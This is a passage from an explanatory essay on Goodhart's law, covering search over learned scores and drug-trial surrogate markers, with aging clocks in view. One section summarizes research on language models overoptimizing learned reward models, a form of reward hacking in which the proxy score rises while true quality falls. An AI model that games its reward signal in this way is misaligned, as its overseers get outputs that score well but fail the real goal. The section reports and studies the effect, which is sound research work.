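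The model's errors also tend to grow as candidates become less like the training data, because it had no similar examples to correct its predictions. This matters less for a fixed list of familiar drugs than for a program that generates its own candidates. Such a program can move to wherever the score is highest, which may well be where the model is least reliable.

All of this falls under Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four versions. The regressional version is selection for noise, as in the formula above. The extremal version occurs when the search leaves the range in which the score was accurate. In the causal version, the score and the goal are correlated, but changing the score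 doesn't change the goal. The adversarial version involves deliberate manipulation, as when a company designs a supplement to shift the sites that a well-known clock measures.

### When large errors are common

When errors are normally distributed, searching more options still slightly improves the expected result. It may not if errors have heavier tails than true effects, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme benefits.

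Suppose everything stays as before, except that one compound in 1,000 interferes with the laboratory test and adds 30 points to its score without affecting health. A search of 100 compounds usually includes no such compound, and the winner's expected true effect is about 0.7. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will almost certainly win. Searching 1,000 compounds instead of 100 therefore raises the average winning score from about 10 to about 23 but lowers the winner's expected true effect to about 0.4.

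A score of 30 would look suspicious if the next best compound scored 10. Errors that come in all sizes are harder to spot. If they follow a power law, for instance, the winner's expected true effect falls back toward the average of all candidates as more are searched, so a wide enough search is hardly better than picking a candidate at random.

### Molecules designed to please a model

Programs can propose far more molecules than chemists can make, so drug designers often rank them with a learned score. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined what such searches find. They used three public sets of molecules, each tested for activity against one protein, and split each set in half. The search tried to raise the score given by a model trained on the first half. Two other models served only as checks. One was trained on the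 same half with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the second half. All the models were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of decision trees that vote "active".

Three search programs raised the target score, but the scores from the two control models ended much lower than the target score on average and sometimes fell during the search. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting peculiarities of one model or one half of the data, because real activity should have raised all three scores.

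Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed its cause. They set aside a tenth of the original molecules, added close chemical relatives, and compared the three models on these before any search. On the molecules that the target model scored highest, the scores from the model trained on the other half already differed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, the top molecules had target scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but control scores below 0.2. The gaps during the search were no larger than these initial differences would predict.

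The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start, partly by using more trees and making each tree less sensitive to single molecules. They also started each search from molecules like those in the training data. In these two tasks, the gap largely disappeared.

This is a good reply to the claim that search programs are at fault, though the authors grant that it doesn't rule out some exploitation. It is less reassuring for someone who has to choose a molecule. The optimizer's curse predicts the initial disagreement, because molecules picked for a high score from one model get lower scores from another, with or without a search program. Even when all three models agreed, some of the designs weren't useful because their chemistry was poor, such as long chains containing sulfur–sulfur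 bonds.

Newer models have the same problem. In *PairIT*, Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on chemical formulas to improve a given molecule by small edits. They compared two property models, a random forest and a neural network called MiniMol, on four properties, including antiviral activity and the ability to enter the brain. The two models agreed on the active-or-inactive label for 70% to 88% of ordinary test molecules, but for only 52% to 72% of generated ones. Some of the drop may be because the researchers used the random forest to help choose which molecules to keep.

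Their reinforcement-learning experiment is harder to explain that way. When nothing rewarded similarity to the starting molecule, the program exploited the property model by settling on molecules unlike the starting one. The share of molecules that counted as valid, new and improved fell to 0% for brain entry and 22% for antiviral activity. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that plan and carry out molecular design, still warns of high-scoring molecules that are toxic, unstable or hard to make.

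### Designs tested against a known answer

Two models can disagree and both be wrong, so experiments with a known truth are more informative. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) assembled eight design problems in *Design-Bench*. Each method used a fixed set of past designs and their measured values to propose 128 new designs, without further measurements. The researchers then scored the proposals with a simulation, a complete table of measurements or, for some tasks, a separate model built by experts.

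The simplest method trained a neural network to predict a design's value, then changed each of the 128 best designs in the data in 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the prediction. The table shows the true values, on a normalized scale, of the best proposal and the best design already in the data. The ensemble averaged the predictions of five networks, and the conservative model learned to give lower predictions to unfamiliar designs.

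| Task | Best in the data | One network | Ensemble of five | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.944 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.633 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.973 |

For the robot, the search started with the best bodies already known and made them worse. The comparison favors the search because it counts only the best of the 128 proposals, and a designer would have to test them all to find it. For the molecules, a single network did badly on average, but its results varied widely between runs.

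Simple search did very well on the DNA task, where each design is a sequence of eight letters. The most likely reason seems to be that the data covered about half of all possible sequences, so the search could hardly get far from familiar examples. Searching a learned score can therefore work when the data cover the options well, but an aging clock used to assess a new kind of drug has much poorer coverage.

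More recent methods often restrict the search explicitly. *ConfHit* (2026) offers statistical guarantees about sets of designed molecules, but in its experiments it first discards candidates that look too different from the training data, so the guarantees cover only the remaining candidates.

### Language models and a learned reward

The most detailed measurements come from language models. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Gao and colleagues measured how far this training can go before it does harm. Human judgments were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller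 reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

In one version of the experiment, the language model wrote *n* answers and the smaller reward model picked the best. In the other, reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. Both times the true reward first rose and later fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. For picking the best of *n*, the true gain followed

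R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted well when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

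They also derived the variance formula given earlier and noted that it can't explain a decline, since with normally distributed errors the true reward should rise with the score. They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model would keep giving them higher scores even after extra length stopped helping. The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models and more comparisons, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

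The true reward in this experiment was the output of a large model, so the experiment could not detect any human preference that model had missed. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments as the truth. The problem remained after they corrected for the length of answers.

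Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a search should go for a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory, which treats the task as choosing among normally distributed rewards, gives an achievable gain that grows roughly as

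√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the original model, equal to *d*² in the formula above. Once K exceeds about ln M, further search brings no further gain and risks a decline. In terms of picking the best of *n*, the number of answers worth searching grows at most roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

The best true reward in the experiments closely followed √(ln M), where M is the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, the R-squared was 0.99, although ln M fitted almost as well. On either curve, a tenfold increase in data adds no more reward than the previous tenfold increase did. These numbers don't apply to aging clocks, but a small data set probably can't support a very large search with a clock either.

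### Remedies and the errors they leave

One obvious precaution is to check the winner with a model that played no part in the search. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a check for a molecule generator called CoMole. The researchers kept the generated molecules fixed and re-scored them with three alternative models. CoMole ranked first under all three, though the order of some competing methods changed. This is decent evidence that CoMole had not merely exploited one scoring model. But all the models were trained on the same data, so errors in the data could have skewed all their scores. The check is also no longer independent if researchers use it to choose between runs, because the second model then becomes part of the search.

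Ensembles apply several models and use their average or lowest prediction. In the robot task, averaging five networks raised the result from 0.293 to 0.445, and taking the lowest prediction raised it to 0.479. Both fell short of the best design in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that, for language models, ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

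Suppose the error variance of 9 in the worked example comes equally from random measurement error, errors specific to one model, and errors shared by every available model. The table gives the result of picking the best-scoring of 1,000 compounds.

| What the laboratory uses | Winning score | Expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, one model | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Many readings, one model | 8.6 | 1.2 |
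| Many readings, many models | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| The true effect itself | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Even with unlimited readings and unlimited models, the laboratory gets only half of the available benefit. The error that all the models share is a third of the original error variance, but it accounts for most of the lost benefit. The laboratory would not notice this error by looking for disagreement between models, because they all make it. Aging clocks could easily share errors, since many are trained on untreated people and many use methylation in blood. If a drug resets methylation sites that several clocks rely on but doesn't improve health, the scores from those clocks may all improve anyway.

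Penalizing unfamiliar inputs addresses a different part of the problem. In the robot task, the conservative model reached 0.944, far above the ensembles. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for cancer drugs that block a protein called EGFR, while also optimizing how the body would absorb and break down the molecule. The search gave a molecule no reward unless it was similar enough to the training data of every model in use. Without this restriction, the predicted scores improved but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. The restricted search produced promising candidates, including an approved drug, even though the researchers had removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data.

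A strict similarity rule may leave no molecule that satisfies every model, while a loose one allows unreliable predictions again, so Yoshizawa and colleagues had their program adjust the thresholds as it ran. How distance is measured also matters. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a language model for drifting from its original behavior had only the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from that behavior. Lawrence and colleagues needed a direct penalty on chemical dissimilarity, because limiting changes in their program's overall behavior didn't keep its molecules close to the starting ones.

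A score can be wrong about a treatment even when the input resembles the training data. If a drug gives a sixty-year-old the methylation pattern of a healthy fifty-five-year-old, no check for unusual patterns will flag it, whether or not the person's health has changed. Penalizing unfamiliar drugs instead of unusual patterns would exclude the new kinds of treatment that researchers most want to find.

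Limiting the search helps when more searching would do harm. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising, but Langevin and colleagues point out that this requires holding back data that would have improved the main model. When errors are normally distributed, a limit only reduces the benefit. In the original example, cutting the search from 1,000 compounds to 100 lowers the expected true effect from 1.0 to 0.8. A limit also can't correct the ranking of candidates already tested.

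New outcome data can correct errors that models share, because the data don't come from the models. *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller, 2026) introduces a method that picks one promising molecule at a time, evaluates it with the resource-intensive target measure, and uses the result to update both the predictive model and the program that proposes molecules. The method achieved leading results on a standard benchmark with a tenth of the evaluations that other methods used. Those evaluations were computer calculations, so more of them would not correct a flaw in the calculation itself.

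Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated updating might help language models. If developers collect new judgments and retrain the reward model in *k* equal stages, their reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. This assumes that the formula's coefficients stay the same at every stage, and the retraining would not reduce the loss from selecting noise. The new data must also measure the outcome itself, because more clock readings would reduce random error but repeat the clock's systematic errors. For a clock meant to predict survival, outcome data may take years to collect.

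## Drug trials in which the marker improved

For decades, doctors have prescribed drugs because they improve a marker such as cholesterol or bone density. For some of these drugs, researchers later ran randomized trials large enough to count deaths, heart attacks or fractures. Four cases became standard warnings because the marker improved but patients fared no better, or fared worse. Treatments that lowered LDL cholesterol or the amount of HIV in the blood, however, did save lives.

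### Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the beats, although nobody knew whether this prevented deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of the drugs. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that researchers first monitored 2,309 patients with a portable heart monitor to find a drug that reduced each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients, and only these patients entered the randomized comparison with placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.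 NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown. The usual explanation is that both drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle. This suppresses the extra beats, but when part of the heart is short of blood, a slow signal can start circling and set off a fatal rhythm. Nonlethal problems were about equally common in both groups, so milder side effects would not have revealed the danger.

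In Chen and colleagues' hypothetical heart-rhythm example, the drug improved the marker in one hidden group of patients and worsened it in another. That explanation fits CAST poorly, because the marker had improved in every patient before randomization. The drug more likely caused harm in a way that bypassed the marker. CAST is also the closest precedent for adjusting a drug until a patient's clock reading falls. The doctors knew that the drug had improved the marker in each patient, yet treatment more than doubled the death rate.

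### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

HDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks and strokes. Tall (2007), in *CETP inhibitors to increase HDL cholesterol levels*, gives two further reasons for trying to raise it: statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, reduce cardiovascular risk by only about a third, and people who inherit a deficiency of CETP, the protein that the drug torcetrapib blocks, have high HDL.

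*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 high-risk patients received a statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% in the patients taking torcetrapib, and LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 24.9%. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with the statin alone and their death rate was 58% higher, and the trial ended early.

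The drug's side effects included a 5.4 mm Hg rise in systolic blood pressure, lower potassium and higher aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. Among treated patients, those whose potassium fell more than the median had a higher risk of death. Blood pressure alone doesn't explain the deaths, since patients with larger increases in blood pressure had lower mortality, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

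Toxicity could explain the deaths, but there was little sign that it masked a benefit from raising HDL. HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum* describes a separate imaging trial in which torcetrapib did not slow the growth of plaque in the coronary arteries. In a later trial of 15,871 patients, a related drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about 30% with hardly any effect on blood pressure, but made no difference to cardiovascular events. People with a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL don't have fewer heart attacks either. So HDL cholesterol is probably more a sign of good health than a cause of it, and torcetrapib was also toxic.

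### Fluoride and bone density

People with low bone density break more bones. Fluoride stimulates bone formation, and according to Cochrane's 2000 review *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine*, doctors had used it to treat osteoporosis for over 30 years.

The best-known trial enrolled 202 women with osteoporosis who had already fractured vertebrae. All of them took calcium, and half also took 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day. Over four years, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, compared with placebo. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures in other bones, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

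A bone scan measures how much mineral is present, but bone strength also depends on where the mineral is and how well it is built into the bone. Fluoride added spongy bone in the spine while the hard outer bone of the forearm lost 4% of its density, and the new bone seems to have been weaker than normal bone. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, 1994) reported that, in the same trial, the vertebral fracture rate fell to 24 per 100 person-years as spine density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimeter, but was 52 at 1.6 grams. This looks like the extremal version of Goodhart's law, because fluoride moved some patients out of the range in which higher density went with fewer fractures. Riggs and colleagues thought that lower doses might still prevent some vertebral fractures.

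Cochrane pooled 11 trials of fluoride with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal bone density by 16.1%. The relative risk was 0.90 for vertebral fractures (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.14) and 1.85 for other fractures.

### Intensive control of blood sugar

Glycated hemoglobin, or HbA1c, is the share of hemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over about three months. People with type 2 diabetes and a high HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes, so the ACCORD trial tested whether lowering it to near normal would prevent them. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), the trial's main report, covers 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in half of the patients and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the rest, using whatever drugs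 were needed. The groups reached 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

After three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). In the intensive group, 352 patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 371 in the standard group, which is not a clear difference.

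Nobody has found a convincing cause for the extra deaths. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common with intensive treatment but accounted for few of the deaths, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Diabetes on the Net cites the statistician John Lachin's argument that the excess was due to chance, which the confidence interval allows. Two other large trials of intensive treatment found no clear increase in deaths. In *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016), total deaths no longer differed between the groups, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher with intensive treatment. ACCORD is therefore weaker evidence of harm than CAST, and it better supports the narrower conclusion that a large improvement in HbA1c need not lengthen life.

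In ACCORD's intensive group, the extra deaths occurred among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite treatment. Patients who reached low levels did comparatively well, so HbA1c still predicted survival even though lowering it did not improve survival. Anyone who studied only the treated patients could have wrongly concluded that it did. Intensive treatment did slow diabetic eye disease, so HbA1c was a better indicator of the treatment's effect on eye disease than on heart disease.

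### Statins and LDL cholesterol

LDL particles carry cholesterol into the walls of arteries, where it builds up as plaque. In 1994 the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study reported on 4,444 people with heart disease. The statin simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 35%. Over about five years, 182 of the 2,221 people taking it died, compared with 256 of the 2,223 taking a placebo.

Dozens of trials followed. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 of them, with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dl) that treatment lowered LDL cholesterol, major vascular events fell by about 22% and deaths by about 10%.

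Statin trials alone can't show that the benefit comes from lowering LDL. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) includes a causal diagram in which statins also reduce inflammation and stabilize plaque. If those effects produced all of the benefit, a drug that lowered LDL without them would not help patients.

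Trials of drugs that lower LDL in other ways resolved most of this doubt. Ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut. In a trial of 18,144 patients, adding it to a statin lowered LDL from about 70 to 54 mg/dl and reduced cardiovascular events from 34.7% to 32.7% over seven years, about what would be expected from the statin trials. In a trial of 27,564 patients, evolocumab, an antibody against a protein called PCSK9, lowered LDL by 59% and cut events by 15% in about two years. Neither trial showed a reduction in total deaths, so the evidence is stronger for heart attacks than for survival.

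Genetic studies are consistent with the drug trials. In an American cohort, white participants with a variant that weakens PCSK9 had 15% lower LDL and 47% less coronary disease. A drug that lowered LDL by the same amount would prevent less disease, presumably because people with the variant have had low LDL all their lives.

### Viral load in HIV

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. The marker here, viral load, is the amount of the virus's RNA in the blood, so it directly measures the cause of the disease. In a 1997 American trial of 1,156 patients, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs reduced the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%, and the fall in viral load matched this benefit.

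The SMART trial, published in 2006, randomly assigned 5,472 people with HIV either to continuous antiretroviral treatment or to treatment that paused whenever their CD4 count was high enough. Viral load rose during the pauses. Serious opportunistic disease or death occurred in 120 people in the group that paused and 47 in the group that didn't, a hazard ratio of 2.6.

SMART also allows a rough check of Prentice's equation, which requires people with the same surrogate values to face the same risk whatever their treatment. When the investigators adjusted for each person's latest viral load and CD4 count, the hazard ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.5; with perfect surrogates, it would have fallen to 1. The two markers accounted for much of the harm but apparently not all of it, though confounding could bias this adjustment, as it could any comparison of people with the same surrogate value.

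The CD4 count also strongly predicts survival in HIV, but raising it with interleukin-2, which makes CD4 cells multiply, did not help patients live longer or avoid illness. In a trial of 4,111 patients already on HIV drugs, interleukin-2 raised the count by about 160 cells per microliter but did not reduce opportunistic disease or deaths. HIV drugs raise the count by stopping the virus, which interleukin-2 does not do.

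### What set the successes apart

Neither a plausible biological mechanism nor a close association with outcomes distinguishes the markers that succeeded from those that failed. Every failed marker had such a mechanism, and HDL even had a genetic argument in its favor. All the markers, including the failed ones, had prognostic value.

The clearest difference is that unrelated ways of lowering LDL, or of suppressing HIV, led to similar benefits. Each kind of drug has its own side effects, so it is unlikely that they all prevented heart attacks by separate routes, in rough proportion to how far they lowered LDL. Blood pressure has similar support. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial report that justified using blood pressure by citing 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions were associated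 with fewer strokes and deaths.

Treatments that lower blood sugar more do not always prevent more deaths. In 2015, a trial of 7,020 people with diabetes found that empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%, although it lowered HbA1c by at most about half a percentage point. ACCORD's intensive treatment produced about twice that difference in HbA1c but did not reduce deaths.

Natural genetic differences help because people receive their genes before they become ill, so illness can't have caused the difference in the marker. But a gene can affect health by several routes, and comparing people by their genes shows the effect of a lifelong difference rather than the effect of a pill started at sixty.

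Both kinds of evidence were persuasive because large trials had counted heart attacks and deaths. LDL became a trusted surrogate only after researchers had measured these outcomes many times.

### Why LDL does not vouch for every drug that lowers it

Patients in ILLUMINATE started with an LDL level of about 80 mg/dl, so a 24.9% reduction was about 0.5 mmol/l. Based on the statin figures, that reduction should have multiplied the rate of major events by 0.78^0.5, or about 0.88, but the actual hazard ratio was 1.25.

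Evacetrapib, another CETP blocker, lowered LDL cholesterol by 31% in a trial of 12,092 patients without torcetrapib's toxicity, but the rate of cardiovascular events did not change. A likely reason is that the usual test measures the cholesterol inside LDL particles, while damage to arteries depends more on the number of particles. Statins reduce both, whereas CETP blockers remove cholesterol from the particles but reduce their number much less. Even the best-supported marker in cardiology turns out to be a stand-in, which only became important when a new kind of drug lowered the marker much more than the number of particles.

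Hormone treatment after menopause is a third example. Estrogen with progestin lowered LDL by about 13% in the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, but coronary disease was about a quarter more common in the treated group. The same treatment raised bone density and prevented fractures, so the change in bone density correctly predicted a clinical benefit, unlike the change in LDL.

### Measuring the association across trials

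Researchers can estimate how well a surrogate works by comparing many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a sloping line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome.

Write *aᵢ* for the true effect on the surrogate in trial *i* and *bᵢ* for the true effect on the outcome, such as the logarithm of the hazard ratio. The model is

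*bᵢ* = *c* + *m*·*aᵢ* + *uᵢ*

The slope *m* is the change in the outcome effect for each unit of surrogate effect. The intercept *c* should be close to zero, because a treatment that leaves a good surrogate alone should also leave the outcome alone. The term *uᵢ* is the part of the outcome effect that the surrogate misses. If it has variance ψ², the trial-level R² is

R² = *m*²·Var(*a*) / (*m*²·Var(*a*) + ψ²)

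Trials give only estimates of the true effects, based on a limited number of patients. Bujkiewicz and colleagues therefore advise against ordinary regression, which treats the estimates as exact. Giving more weight to trials with precise outcome results helps, but still ignores the error in the surrogate effects. The errors in the surrogate and outcome effects are also correlated, because both effects are estimated from the same patients. If chance puts healthier people in the treated group, the surrogate and the outcome will both look better, so the estimated effects can be correlated across trials even when the true effects aren't. Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend methods that model both errors and the correlation between them.

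The model also gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit in a new trial. Suppose the line is known exactly, *c* is 0, each unit of improvement in the surrogate lowers the log hazard ratio by 0.25, and *u* has a standard deviation of 0.05. A new drug would then need to improve the surrogate by at least 1.96 × 0.05 / 0.25, or about 0.4 units, for the 95% prediction range to exclude "no benefit". If the standard deviation of *u* were 0.15, the drug would need to improve the surrogate by about 1.2 units.

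Four invented trials show that association across patients is a separate question. Each trial has 1,000 treated patients and an identical control group of 1,000. The fifth column gives the deaths expected if treated patients died at the same rates as control patients with the same clock readings.

| Treatment | Patients with high readings | Death rate, low readings | Death rate, high readings | Deaths implied by the clock | Actual deaths |
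|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 500 | 10% | 30% | 200 | 200 |
| Drug A | 400 | 10% | 30% | 180 | 180 |
| Drug B | 300 | 14% | 42% | 160 | 224 |
| Drug C | 200 | 16% | 48% | 140 | 224 |
| Drug D | 100 | 15% | 45% | 120 | 180 |

In every group, patients with high readings die at three times the rate of patients with low ones. Yet across the four trials, the correlation between the drop in high readings and the change in deaths is exactly zero. Drug D reduces high readings four times as much as drug A, and each prevents 20 deaths. Drugs B and C also reduce high readings more than A does, but each causes 24 extra deaths. Enrolling more patients in these trials would only make the threefold difference in death rates more certain.

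### Bone density, from warning to accepted surrogate

Despite the fluoride result, changes in bone density have since been found to predict much of a drug's effect on fractures. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, used individual records from 22 placebo-controlled trials with more than 122,000 participants. Changes in hip density after two years accounted for 73% of the variation between trials in the effect on vertebral fractures and 71% in the effect on all fractures that came to medical attention (clinical fractures). Hip density had to rise by about 2% more on the drug than on placebo to predict fewer clinical fractures. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) accepted hip density as a validated surrogate for trials in women with postmenopausal osteoporosis.

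The figures are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for the 73% runs from 33% to 84%, and Vilaca and colleagues used the weighted regression that Bujkiewicz and colleagues think is liable to understate uncertainty. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes a German institute's cut-offs for surrogates in cancer trials. A surrogate counts as reliable if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less. The limits for hip density and vertebral fractures are about 0.57 and 0.92, so by these cut-offs hip density would be an uncertain surrogate.

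Vilaca and colleagues argue that the relationship holds whatever a drug's mechanism. But most of the trials, including 12 of the 14 behind the 73%, tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, and none tested fluoride. In similar regressions, a 6% gain in hip density goes with about 40% fewer hip fractures. Fluoride raised density in the neck of the thigh bone by twice that much, yet fractures outside the spine tripled. Regressions based on the drugs tested so far can therefore be far off for a drug that builds abnormal bone.

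A surrogate can also predict its own outcome accurately without revealing a different harm. Odanacatib, which slows bone breakdown by an unusual mechanism, prevented fractures, and in every analysis the reduction was at or near what its effect on bone density predicted. Its maker abandoned it in 2016 because it raised the risk of stroke.

### How many surrogates in use pass the test

Few surrogates have evidence as good as that for hip density. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed selected British decisions about cancer drugs and found that the decision documents reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6 of 37 proposed surrogates. Some of those measures were of the wrong kind. One decision, for example, relied on the finding that patients whose tumors disappeared after treatment died at about half the rate of other patients.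 This is an association among patients, and the markers for drugs B and C in the table had one too.

*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 12 surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, had consistently strong evidence. In colon cancer that had not spread to distant organs, its median trial-level R² was 0.92, meaning that treatments' effects on disease-free survival accounted for 92% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. In cancer that had spread, the median R² was 0.55 for the time until the tumor grew and 0.33 for tumor shrinkage.

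The broadest survey outside cancer is from 2024. Emory University reports that 22 of 37 markers on an FDA list for chronic diseases had no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the marker to effects on any clinical outcome. Most of the others lacked strong evidence. However, the lack of a published meta-analysis doesn't mean that a marker was tested and failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA officials say that they also consider biological evidence and their own unpublished analyses of trials. Outsiders can't judge how good those analyses are, so the share of markers that would pass is unknown. The surveys do show that regulators and health services often use a surrogate before anyone has published the evidence that would justify it.

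### From single markers to learned scores

The failed markers were single measurements that researchers chose for a biological reason, whereas an algorithm chooses an aging clock's many inputs for how well they predict. This makes the clock a weaker treatment target in one respect. Cardiologists could trace LDL from the blood into the artery wall, design several drugs against it and work out why CETP blockers didn't fit the pattern. Nobody can do the same for a weighted sum of 513 methylation sites when most of the sites' effects on health are unknown. Two drugs can also lower the same clock through different sites, so agreement between them would be harder to interpret than agreement between statins and ezetimibe.

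Defenders of clocks can fairly reply that a composite score should be less likely than a single marker to improve when health does not, which is why surrogate indexes use many measurements. If a score averages ten equally weighted markers, a drug like fluoride that greatly improves one of them without improving health moves the score by only a tenth as much as that marker. A drug that improves all ten is more likely to be doing something useful. A composite may also include a marker that the drug makes worse, such as blood pressure in the case of torcetrapib.

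Torcetrapib allows a rough test of the reply. Consider a composite of HDL cholesterol, LDL cholesterol and blood pressure, with HDL weighted by its association with coronary disease in untreated people. In large cohorts, an HDL level 15 mg/dl higher is associated with about 22% less coronary disease. Torcetrapib raised HDL by about 35 mg/dl, which multiplies the predicted risk by 0.78^(35/15), or 0.56. The fall in LDL multiplies it by 0.88. In the blood pressure trials, each reduction of 10 mm Hg cut major cardiovascular events by about 20%, so torcetrapib's rise of 5.4 mm Hg multiplies the risk by about 1.13. The product of the three factors is 0.56, which implies that the drug would prevent nearly half of all events, but it increased them by a quarter. The composite includes the rise in blood pressure, but the large improvement in HDL outweighs it. Training a model on untreated people would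 not reduce HDL's weight, because HDL does predict which of them stay well.

The protection from averaging also depends on the inputs changing separately, but methylation sites often change together. Different types of white blood cell have different methylation patterns, so a drug that changes the mix of cells in the blood can shift hundreds of sites at once. In that case, averaging 500 inputs may give hardly more protection against a misleading score than averaging five.

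Reporting a composite's inputs separately preserves more of its advantage than adding them up. In ILLUMINATE, changes in potassium, bicarbonate and aldosterone were the investigators' best clue that the drug had an unintended effect. A single overall risk score would have shown a large improvement and hidden those changes.

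## What cohort, genetic and repeat-measurement studies show about clocks

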